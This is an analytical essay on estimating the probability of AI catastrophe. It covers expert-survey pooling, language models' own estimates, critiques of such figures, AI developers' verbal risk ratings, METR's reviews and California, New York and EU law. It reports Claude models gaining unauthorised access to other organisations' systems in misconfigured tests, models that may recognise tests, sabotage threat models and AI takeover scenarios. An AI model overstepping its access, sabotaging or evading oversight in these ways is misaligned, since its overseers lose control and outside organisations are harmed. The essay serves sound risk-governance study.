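In 2026 the Institute asked the panel about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. In an article that Insider.gr summarised in Greek, Bloomberg called the Institute's surveys the best attempt it knew of to answer whether AI will kill everyone. Bloomberg concluded that AI probably won't, but that the odds are still worrying. Using a panel this way is natural, but it turns a report of what various people believe into advice about what the reader should believe.

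### Turning many answers into one

Anyone who wants a single figure has to pool the experts' answers, and the result can depend more on the pooling method than on which experts were asked. If three experts give probabilities of 0.1%, 5% and 50%, the mean is about 18% and the median is 5%.

- The mean is (0.1% + 5% + 50%)/3, or about 18.4%.
- The median is 5%.
- The geometric mean of the odds is about 3.6%. The odds are 1/999, 1/19 and 1. Their product is about 0.0000527, the cube root of that is 0.0375, and odds of 0.0375 are a probability of 3.6%.

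The mean is the right figure for somebody who thinks exactly one of the three experts has the correct probability and has no idea which. The highest answer accounts for 16.7 of the mean's 18.4 percentage points. If the most optimistic expert said one in a billion instead of 0.1%, the mean would only fall to 18.3%.

The median suits someone who considers extreme answers mistakes or gestures. It would stay at 5% if the most worried expert moved from 50% to 99%, which is useful if that expert is careless but a serious flaw if she has discovered something. Medians can also break the rules of probability, as they did for the three engineers who each feared a different failure.

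Pooling by odds assumes that each answer is an equally reliable reading of the same evidence, with errors as likely to multiply the odds by some factor as to divide them by it. Unlike the mean, it gives the same result whether the experts pool before or after they see new evidence, so the firm's two members who began at 1% and 9% would reach 24% in either order. But the method is extremely sensitive to low answers. If the optimist says one in a billion, the pooled figure falls from 3.6% to 0.04%, and if she says zero, it falls to zero. Some of the AI researchers answered 0%, so the method can't be used on their survey answers unless the zeros are first changed or removed.

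All three methods assume that the experts have mostly seen the same evidence. If each had separate evidence, the pooled probability could lie outside the range of their answers, just as two witnesses who each make a suspect's guilt fairly likely can together make it almost certain. The calculation would then also require the probability each expert started from before seeing that evidence. Suppose two experts with independent evidence give 15% and 20%. If both started at 50%, each has found evidence against a catastrophe, and the pooled probability is about 4%. It rises to about 81% if both started at 1%, because each has then found strong evidence for a catastrophe. Surveys that collect only final probabilities do not show which of these cases is closer to the truth.

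### Do language models agree for good reasons?

In November 2026, Kauk put Grace and colleagues' general question to 241 language models from 33 developers. He asked each model five times for a probability, a 90% interval, a most likely cause and a short explanation. The median probability was 10.0%, the mean was 10.2%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points, against 23 for the human researchers. Loss of control over AI was the most likely cause in 88% of answers.

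The language models' close agreement is weaker evidence that the common material supports something near 10% than the same agreement among 241 careful analysts working separately would be. Developers train the models on much of the same text, including published surveys on this question, and then adjust them in similar ways. Kauk found that 18% of the explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and he concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements.

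If the errors of any two models have a correlation of r, then by a standard formula n models provide as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. So 241 models are equivalent to about two independent ones if the correlation is 0.5, and to fewer than ten even if it is only 0.1. The narrow spread cannot show that the correlation is low, because an error shared by all the models shifts their answers together and leaves the spread unchanged.

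Two of Kauk's results are harder to explain as simple copying. More expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% for a typical model at the lowest prices to 13% at the highest. Letting a model reason for longer hardly changed its estimate but raised the upper end of its interval. Price is only a rough measure of capability, but if more capable models do give higher estimates, they may be evaluating the arguments better or reproducing more faithfully what worried specialists have written.

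Kauk suggests two tests that could help separate these explanations. Developers could withhold published estimates from a model's training data and see whether it still outputs about 10%, and researchers could check whether the estimates change with measured capabilities. Until somebody runs these tests, the agreement is better evidence of what the training data contained than of what a reasonable observer would believe. Kauk also warns that model outputs are not beliefs, so 10% may not be anyone's credence. Someone who gets similar estimates from several models could easily conclude that human experts agree too.

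### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on any of these probabilities. A state that restricts what people may do owes them a justification, and in their view a liberal state should not rely on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction from AI.

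*Inductive* estimates come from past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. Which drivers count as similar is a matter of judgement, but a different choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. Extinction from AI has no usable reference class because it is too unlike anything that has happened.

*Deductive* estimates come from a trusted model of how the world works. Astronomers have never recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but they have seen thousands of small impacts, and they can use physics to relate an asteroid's size to how often asteroids of that size hit and how much damage they do. A similar estimate for AI would depend on technological progress and how people will govern it, and nobody has a tested model of either.

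That leaves *subjective* estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that no record can establish a forecaster's skill at making such estimates, so a good record can't take the place of an explanation. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they consider. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. Telling them apart with 95% confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts under the *logarithmic score*, which rates a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, and about a trillion under the Brier score. The logarithmic score also imposes an infinite penalty on a forecaster who says zero and is wrong, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to err on the high side.

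They suspect that self-selection also inflates published figures. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Pooling their answers does not remove a bias that most of them share.

The argument about track records is very hard to answer and applies to everyone in the debate, but it supports less than Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from it. They also write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader replied beneath the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in those claims either. The same reader accepted their advice to choose policies that do good even if the risk is negligible, but asked whether the policies should also do good if the risk is high.

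Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict people's freedom. That is a defensible principle of government, but it does not reduce the risk. People exposed to the risk could reply, as a neighbour of the plant might, that the burden falls on whoever endangers others. Who bears the burden is a moral question that a lack of good estimates cannot settle.

Another of the essay's readers questioned which event the forecasters have in mind. For an asteroid, one can ask how likely a collision is if nobody tries to prevent it. AI developers try to make their systems controllable as part of making a useful product, so there is no natural "do nothing" case. A forecaster may give a low figure because she expects governments to act in time, and a government that took her figure as a reason not to act would make it wrong. Saeri and colleagues reduce this problem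 with their two scenarios, although they still had to define what "business as usual" includes.

### Reference classes that people have proposed

Forecasters have nonetheless compared AI with various past events. The concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's study was influenced by a comparison of advanced AI to a new and more intelligent species. Some earlier species fared badly when humans arrived, which suggests a high risk, but none of them designed its more intelligent competitor or could test it beforehand. Narayanan and Kapoor reject animal extinctions as a reference class because they don't help predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

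Treating AI as another major technology, like the steam engine or electricity, suggests a much lower risk, because none of those ended humanity. This record is weak evidence, however, since there have been few such technologies and nobody would be here to record a failure. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, add that the comparison with earlier automation no longer holds once AI can do research, because AI could then speed up its own improvement.

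Another possible reference class is accidents that killed large numbers of people. There have been enough of these to estimate a frequency, but they provide little evidence about a disaster that would have to be thousands of times larger.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who led the research on superforecasters, argues that events which look unique usually belong to several reference classes. No country had ever left the euro when Greece seemed likely to do so in 2015, but forecasters could look at failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that extinction from AI resembles its proposed reference classes far less than a Greek exit resembled its own. They are probably right, but they admit the difference is one of degree, and even a poor reference class can discourage a forecaster from going straight to 0% or 100%.

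Growiec and Prettner see no precedent or close analogy, so they divide the question into parts. They ask for the probability that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives (p₁), that it then takes over the important decisions (p₂), that its goals conflict with human welfare (p₃), and that, if its goals are good at first, they later go wrong and nobody can correct them (p₄). The total is:

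p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

If all four probabilities are 50%, the total is about 19%. If the technology is certain to arrive, and the other three are 30%, 30% and 50%, it is about 20%. Two people who agree on the total may therefore disagree about the parts and favor different policies. One might want to delay the technology, and the other to make sure that humans keep control. The formula derives the total deductively, but its inputs are guesses, as Growiec and Prettner acknowledge. They know of no expert estimates of the four probabilities.

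In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) think the difficulty begins before anyone assigns a probability, because nobody can list the events that need one. They propose that one group write detailed stories of possible AI catastrophes and that insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. A government programme has asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb spreading radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. Each new story adds a possible catastrophe that nobody had imagined, so a total based on the stories should miss less than one based on history alone.

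The underwriters' figures would still be credences, with no record of past losses to check them against. A vivid story can also make an event seem more likely than it is. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people often rate a detailed scenario as more probable than a vaguer one that includes it. Carpenter and colleagues want the storytellers and the underwriters to work independently, which may reduce this bias. Their method would at least produce written reasons that outsiders could challenge, and the lack of such reasons is Narayanan and Kapoor's main complaint.

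### Separating evidence from ignorance

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, would still ask experts for probabilities, but would also ask them how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not.

He explains the difference with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and know nothing about the other three.

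- **Belief** is the share of the die that you know to be stars, 1/6.
- **Plausibility** is the share that could be stars, which is everything except the two known blanks, 4/6.
- The probability of rolling a star is 1/3, if the hidden sides have stars as often as the visible ones.

The probability depends on what you assume about the hidden sides, but Belief and Plausibility do not. Someone who thinks each hidden side is equally likely to be a star or a blank would expect 1.5 stars among them and put the probability at 2.5/6, or about 42%. The gap between Belief and Plausibility, 3/6, measures ignorance of the hidden sides and would disappear if you could turn the die over.

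Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. For the die they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. He calculates a probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two. The views [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] therefore both give a probability of 25%, although the first expert knows all there is to know and the second knows almost nothing. A government might reasonably respond to the first by preparing for the catastrophe and to the second by funding research.

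Lohn applies this to the groups that gave 0.1% and 25%. The sceptics' view could be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both groups would then see equally little evidence for a catastrophe, and the 250-fold gap would come entirely from how much evidence they see against one. Lohn does not claim that the groups meant this, since nobody asked them. Their stated reasons suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for a catastrophe.

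The conversion works poorly when ignorance is nearly total, because the probability then depends on the ratio of two tiny numbers that no expert could judge reliably. If the second expert raised her certainty of catastrophe from 0.001 to 0.002, her probability would rise from 25% to 40%.

Pooling experts' views is no easier either. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe and whose evidence is independent. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and their Plausibility is 100%. If they represent certainty that no catastrophe will happen, a common method called Dempster's rule gives 4.2% for both Belief and Plausibility. Yager's rule, which counts the conflict between the experts as ignorance, gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn calls this variety of methods, with their sometimes strange results, an important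 shortcoming.

He also concedes that experts may be no better at judging the strength of evidence than at judging probabilities, and perhaps worse, because they have had less practice at it. The extra numbers are still one person's judgement, so they do not turn a credence into a reasonable observer's probability. But they do show whether the expert expects the next piece of evidence to change the estimate much, which 25% alone does not.

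## What AI developers' risk reports say and what the law asks of them

The companies that build the most capable AI systems publish their own risk assessments, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have written rules about what those companies must disclose. Readers mostly have to look at who wrote an assessment, who approved it and what evidence it uses to infer whose probability it states.

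### Whose view Anthropic asks for

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sets out detailed rules for such assessments in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July. The policy commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. The reports should be candid about "how we see the risks of our systems", which describes the beliefs of the company imposing the risk. The procedure fits that reading, since Anthropic's own specialists draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about it.

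Two people therefore decide what the company officially believes. This avoids the problems of averaging many employees' credences, but most of the staff may believe something else.

Anthropic also wants outsiders to review the reports, though not to set the ratings. Reviewers should be experts with no financial interest in the company, and they should publish any disagreement with its main claims. Full review is required when a report is significantly redacted and covers "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace all the company's researchers or double the pace of AI progress. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can also require a public or private outside review of all or part of any report.

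A report counts as "significantly redacted" if the redactions remove information that "a reasonable external safety researcher would consider important" in judging the overall risk. This hypothetical observer's view determines what Anthropic may black out, but not how large the risk is. The company's officers, board or trustees also judge what the researcher would think.

The same policy contains a different standard for the whole industry, under which a developer "should make a strong argument" that its systems will not cause various kinds of catastrophe. An argument's strength depends on the evidence, not on its author's confidence. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what good risk assessment is, and thinks third parties should eventually judge the arguments.

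### Ratings without numbers

The first report under the new policy, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, covers four threats.

| Threat | Overall rating, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models in high-stakes settings | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
| New types of chemical or biological weapon | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

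Anthropic attaches no probabilities to these words, but it concludes that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test", which involves weighing a probability of harm against a benefit. Critics who reject that conclusion therefore cannot tell whether they disagree with the company about the danger or the benefit.

A risk report can be unclear about the event as well as its probability. Anthropic defines sabotage as a model tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, and its example of a very large effect is a 50% proportional increase in that likelihood. Suppose the chance of a global catastrophe is 10% without sabotage, and there is a 1% chance of sabotage that raises it to 15%. The possibility of sabotage then adds 0.05 percentage points to the total risk. "Very low" could describe the 1% or the 0.05 points, which differ by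 a factor of twenty.

The sabotage rating has a longer history than the others. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, records in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that Anthropic had already used the phrase "very low but not negligible" for two older models. In April 2026, Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model. In June it published a system card, the document that accompanies a release, for that model's successor, Mythos 5.

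| Date | Main models | Rating for sabotage or misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

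"Very low" therefore covers at least two levels of risk, and nobody outside the company knows how far apart they are. The definition of the harm also changed, from "catastrophic" outcomes in February to "significantly harmful" ones in April. The summary of the June system card first gave the risk as "low", which Anthropic (2026) corrected to "very low" on 25 June to match the body of the document. A reader might have noticed the error if the summary had given a probability ten times too high, but "low" looked plausible.

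### From graded claims to a rating

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August sets out its argument about misalignment as numbered claims, many with their own verbal grade, such as "unlikely". A central claim is that severe and pervasive misalignment (roughly, dangerous goals that affect a model's behaviour in most situations) is "very unlikely" to be present without anyone having noticed. Four lines of evidence support this claim. Experience with earlier models and the company's alignment assessment each make such misalignment "unlikely", while experiments with deliberately bad training and an examination of how the company trained these models each make it only "somewhat unlikely".

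The conclusion can be stronger than any of the four if they are independent. Suppose a reader starts at 50:50 and thinks "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 40%, taking each line of evidence alone. The corresponding likelihood ratios are 1/4 and 2/3, so the odds of misalignment after all four are:

1/4 × 1/4 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 1/36, a probability of 2.7%

Anthropic also considers it "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm from a model like this. If that means 60%, the chance of a catastrophe by this route is at most about 1.1%. Another reader, who takes the first two phrases to mean 30% and 45%, gets an 11% probability of misalignment and at most a 4.4% chance of catastrophe. Both readings are natural, and their upper bounds on the chance of catastrophe differ by a factor of four.

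Both readers should estimate a higher risk if one mistake could undermine several lines of evidence. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken the alignment assessment and perhaps some of the experience with earlier models. The August report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but Claude can hardly serve as the impartial observer, since it is a subject of the report.

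### Why "very low" became "low"

*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised the misalignment rating in August. The company also thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low", so the higher rating partly reflects caution about how to read the evidence.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during security tests built by the same outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic had disclosed three of the cases in July, before the risk report. A further incident, which the UK's AI Security Institute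 reported from its own tests of Mythos 5, awaits a separate assessment.

People can reasonably disagree about what such cases show. A model that mistakes a real environment for a simulation may have no harmful goals and still do harm. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic. One is that the company told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back.

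New findings and greater uncertainty are hard to separate here, because an incident can raise the probability of harm just by reducing trust in earlier evidence. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% if the company's safety evidence is sound and 5% if it is not. If an incident raises someone's probability that the evidence is unsound from 5% to 20%, their estimate of the overall risk should rise from about 0.3% to 1.1%, even without any direct sign that the models have dangerous goals.

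The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the main subject of the February report. Anthropic found it only in August, because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed some tests with internet access. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, which is some reassurance that it did not miss others like it. The February rating did not take the January incident into account, although the company's own records contained it. An observer with those records and enough time might have given a higher rating in February.

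A second rating got worse for a similar reason. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how the assessment for known types of chemical and biological weapons worsened after Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The company's knowledge changed when it found the gap, but users had been exposed to whatever danger it created throughout those months.

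For automated research, the main change was in Anthropic's confidence. According to Axios, Anthropic wrote that it was less confident than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models. A blogger at ai.rud.is writes that this rating "stays at" low, although it was "very low" in the February table. The blogger may have missed the change, or a revision in between may have changed the rating. A numerical scale would make this kind of confusion unlikely.

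### METR's second opinion

METR's reviews come closest to a reasonable observer's judgement of these reports, because its staff see evidence that the public does not. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Opus 4.6, METR found the evidence generally clear. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", partly because the model had by then been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

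Anthropic did not have this evidence when it released the model, so the two organisations used the same words on different grounds. The evidence is also fairly weak on sabotage, which a capable model would try to hide. If a dangerous model had a 30% chance of showing signs of danger in those weeks, and a safe one had no chance of showing them, seeing no signs would multiply the odds that the model is dangerous by only 0.7. The January incident shows how long a serious event can go unnoticed, although it happened in a test and not in public use.

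METR was less satisfied with the February argument about automated research. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. The main support was a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. These employees know the models better than almost anyone outside the company, but a survey of them mainly shows what those imposing the risk believe. To judge whether that belief is justified, an observer needs the evidence behind the answers.

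METR objected to the argument, so the risk could still have been very low. In its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The threshold concerns what the models can do, so a model can cross it without yet being likely to cause a catastrophe.

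The value of an outside review depends on what the reviewer can see and publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on the internal version of the August report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For the November review, METR had extensive access to private data, and Anthropic could redact only non-public information. METR could also disclose whether its findings depended on anything redacted.

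When a company and its reviewer agree that a risk is "low", they may still mean different probabilities. Anthropic could mean 0.2%, for example, and METR 3%. A common scale would be especially useful for comparing companies, which METR has begun to do. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. In it, METR makes its own assessment instead of commenting on a developer's.

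### Greenblatt's "reasonable evaluator"

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks a risk report is supposed to estimate the risk as a "reasonable evaluator" would assess it in advance. This differs from the policy's phrase, "how we see the risks".

Greenblatt made the point in a dispute about the April update on Mythos Preview. Readers could take a sentence in its first version to mean that Anthropic saw an achievable path to keeping risks low in future. Greenblatt denied that the company had one. He thought that if Anthropic builds extremely powerful AI within about five years, no path had even a 10% chance of keeping the total existential risk it imposes, as a reasonable evaluator would judge it beforehand, below 2%.

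Greenblatt's claim depends on the phrase "in advance." He also thinks Anthropic will probably avoid causing an existential catastrophe, which is consistent with the claim because imposing a risk need not lead to harm.

His 2% is also a total over several years, whereas each report covers only the company's current models. If Anthropic reported every quarter for five years and the risk stayed constant, a 2% total would mean about 0.1% per quarter. If "very low" could mean as much as 1% per quarter, the total over those 20 quarters could reach about 18%. A company can therefore sincerely and even correctly rate the risk from its current models "very low" every time while its overall plan is very dangerous.

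Greenblatt's more serious charge was that Anthropic's employees, including some who write the reports, often do not believe that such a path exists. He cited public remarks by Holden Karnofsky, who works there. The charge rests on Greenblatt's understanding of what colleagues in the field think, not on a survey. If he is right, the official statement expressed more optimism than the people who issued it felt. Jennifer Lackey's example of a tobacco company raises the same problem for accounts that identify a group's belief with its official position.

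Anthropic replied that it had meant only the alignment failures it had found in Mythos Preview. On 10 April, three days after publication, it removed the misleading sentence. Anthropic now claims an achievable path to "significant improvement" for at least those failures, and says in the changelog that the passage does not cover all future alignment risks. Greenblatt thinks an estimate of the risk from the models Anthropic intends to build is missing, and the edit did not add one.

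The policy's wording favours reading the reports as statements of the company's own credence. Greenblatt can point to the demand for strong arguments and to the external reviewers, neither of which would have much purpose if only the company's sincere opinion mattered. Anthropic is probably reporting its own view and hoping that a reasonable evaluator would share it.

### Company heads and their companies' reports

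The heads of AI companies have given much higher figures in public than the word "low" suggests.

- In October 2023, on the investor Logan Bartlett's podcast, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at between 10% and 25%.
- In September 2025, at an event held by Axios, he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".
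- In October 2024, at an investment conference in Riyadh, Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10% to 20%.
- In July 2025, on Lex Fridman's podcast, Google DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis declined to give a number but called the risk non-zero and probably non-negligible.

These are personal credences about vaguely described events. Neither of Amodei's answers is restricted to Anthropic's models or to existing models, so they presumably include misuse by governments and accidents at other companies.

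The whole gap could exist because the two estimates are about different events. Suppose "very low" means that one company's current models have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in each half-year, and that five companies are equally dangerous. The industry's risk is then about 1% a year. If that rate stayed constant, the risk over ten years would be almost 10%. If it grew by a fifth each year as models became more capable, the ten-year risk would be about 23%, which is close to Amodei's figure.

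So a chief executive can say 25% on stage and approve a report that says "very low" without lying either time. But by the same arithmetic, each company's annual risk would be five times as high in the tenth year as in the first, so Anthropic's ratings would have to keep rising unless most of the danger came from its competitors. The reports do not make this obvious, and people who hear only the present rating learn little about how the company's leaders expect it to change.

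### The company's share of the risk

Competitors also matter because the policy distinguishes *absolute* from *marginal* risk. Anthropic's absolute risk is what remains after its own safeguards, while a marginal analysis takes into account the risk that other developers' systems would pose anyway. The February report instead uses "absolute" for the risk across the industry if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

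How much these measures differ depends on the threat. Suppose each of five companies has an independent 1% chance of losing control of its own model with catastrophic results. One company's risk is 1% by the policy's definition, while the absolute risk is 4.9% by the February definition. If one company closed, the absolute risk would fall to 3.9%, so that company's marginal risk is also about 1%.

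Misuse is different because one company's model can substitute for another's. If a terrorist group could get equally good help from any of the five companies' models, and would succeed with probability 2%, closing one company would not lower that probability. Each company could then truthfully report that its marginal risk is zero, although together they have created a 2% risk.

Anthropic's leaders also believe that the company's presence makes other developers safer, which would lower its marginal risk and might make it negative. The policy includes the argument that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. In a reply that thezvi reprints, Amodei calls the strategy a "race to the top" and says it works far better if the company is at the frontier. The strategy rests on a prediction about how competitors react. A neighbour might accept the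 plant managers' estimate of the chance of a failure and still doubt their claim that a worse firm would otherwise have built there.

The policy commits Anthropic to acknowledging when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if its marginal contribution is small. If the absolute risk across the industry is high and the company proceeds partly because of an analysis of that marginal contribution, it must explain the comparison with competitors. If the analysis plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve it alone. Whether the absolute risk is rated "low" or "high" therefore partly determines who makes the decision. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also approve that rating, though they could lose sole control of the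 decision if it is "high".

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind mainly publish judgements of capability, which are hard to compare with Anthropic's ratings of risk.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, a model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" capability if it could open unprecedented new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An internal advisory group then assesses whether the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and the company's leaders decide.

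Axios reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its model Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. "Cannot rule out" mainly means that the evidence did not meet the standard for dismissing the possibility. It is not a credence or a frequency, and someone could say it at 3% or at 60%. In September, OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

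Astra was not necessarily more likely to cause a catastrophe than a model Anthropic rates "low". Suppose one model certainly has a dangerous capability, but its safeguards leave a 0.1% chance of severe harm. It poses less risk than a model with a 60% chance of having the capability and a 1% chance of causing such harm if it does, which is a 0.6% risk overall.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, whose third version appeared in September 2025, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody takes measures to reduce it. The company also sets alert thresholds below those levels. A statement that a model has not reached a critical level is a claim about the risk it would pose without safeguards. Once a model reaches a critical level, the company has to argue separately that its measures reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

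OpenAI's framework also includes a comparison with competitors. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the overall danger has changed, say so publicly, and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. OpenAI itself makes that last judgement, which is about marginal risk.

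### California: foreseeable risk and honest statements

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with certain weapons, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

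"Foreseeable" comes from negligence law and points to what a reasonable observer would foresee. A danger can be foreseeable even if the developer did not foresee it, and a developer's fears do not make a danger foreseeable if no evidence supports them. "Material" suggests that the risk must be large enough to matter, but the Act sets no minimum probability. The largest developers must publish a framework for assessing these risks and summaries of the results, including how much outside evaluators were involved, but they do not have to publish a numerical risk estimate.

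The Act also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. It exempts statements that were both made "in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances". Good faith depends on the speaker's own credence, and reasonableness depends on a reasonable observer's.

Suppose a company tells the public that the risk is 0.1%. If its leaders believe this only because they ignored their own engineers' warnings, the statement is sincere but unreasonable. If the evidence supports 0.1% but the leaders privately believe the risk is 5%, the statement is reasonable but not in good faith. The exception protects neither statement, although a court would still have to find the statement materially false or misleading. In the second case, that finding may depend on the wording, because "the risk is 0.1%" might be defensible, whereas "we believe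 the risk is 0.1%" is untrue.

The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in securities law in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). It held that a sincere opinion in a company's registration statement is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. The company can be liable if it does not hold the opinion, or if it leaves out facts about how it formed the opinion in a way that would mislead a reasonable investor. The case could matter directly to Anthropic, which has now filed its own registration statement, as thezvi mentions. The ruling doesn't determine how a California court would read SB 53.

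A verbal rating is hard to test by any of these standards. A prosecutor could show that "0.1%" is misleading by producing an internal estimate of 5%. If the company had reported only that the risk was "low", the prosecutor would first have to establish what "low" meant, and the company could answer that 5% is low.

Anthropic and SB 53 also use "catastrophic risk" differently. Anthropic says it uses the term in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and deals with SB 53's definition in separate compliance documents. An accident that killed 60 people would count under SB 53, but might be far too small to count towards the ratings in Anthropic's risk reports. A "very low" rating in those reports therefore doesn't imply that the risk of a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it is very low. Calvin complains that the separate compliance framework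 is weaker than the main policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defends it as necessary for flexibility.

### New York and the European Union

New York's legislature passed the first version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. It would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A court would have had to decide how much risk was reasonable, regardless of what the developer believed. The same version prohibited false or misleading statements only if the developer made them knowingly, so whether a statement violated it would have depended on what the developer believed.

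Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. The amended Act, which takes effect in January 2027, drops the ban and closely follows California's approach, including its idea of a foreseeable and material risk. The reasonable-observer standard therefore still helps define the danger that developers must assess and disclose, but it no longer determines whether they may deploy a model.

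The European Union comes closest to requiring a probability. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess *systemic risks*, which the Act defines partly by their "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, using methods that are at least state of the art.

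The Code still allows a company to express its estimate in words, such as a score of "moderate" or a grid that combines "unlikely" with "high impact", instead of as a probability distribution or a range of percentages. The company must decide beforehand which levels of risk it will accept and leave a safety margin for the limits of its evidence. Independent evaluators generally have to test the model as well, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator.

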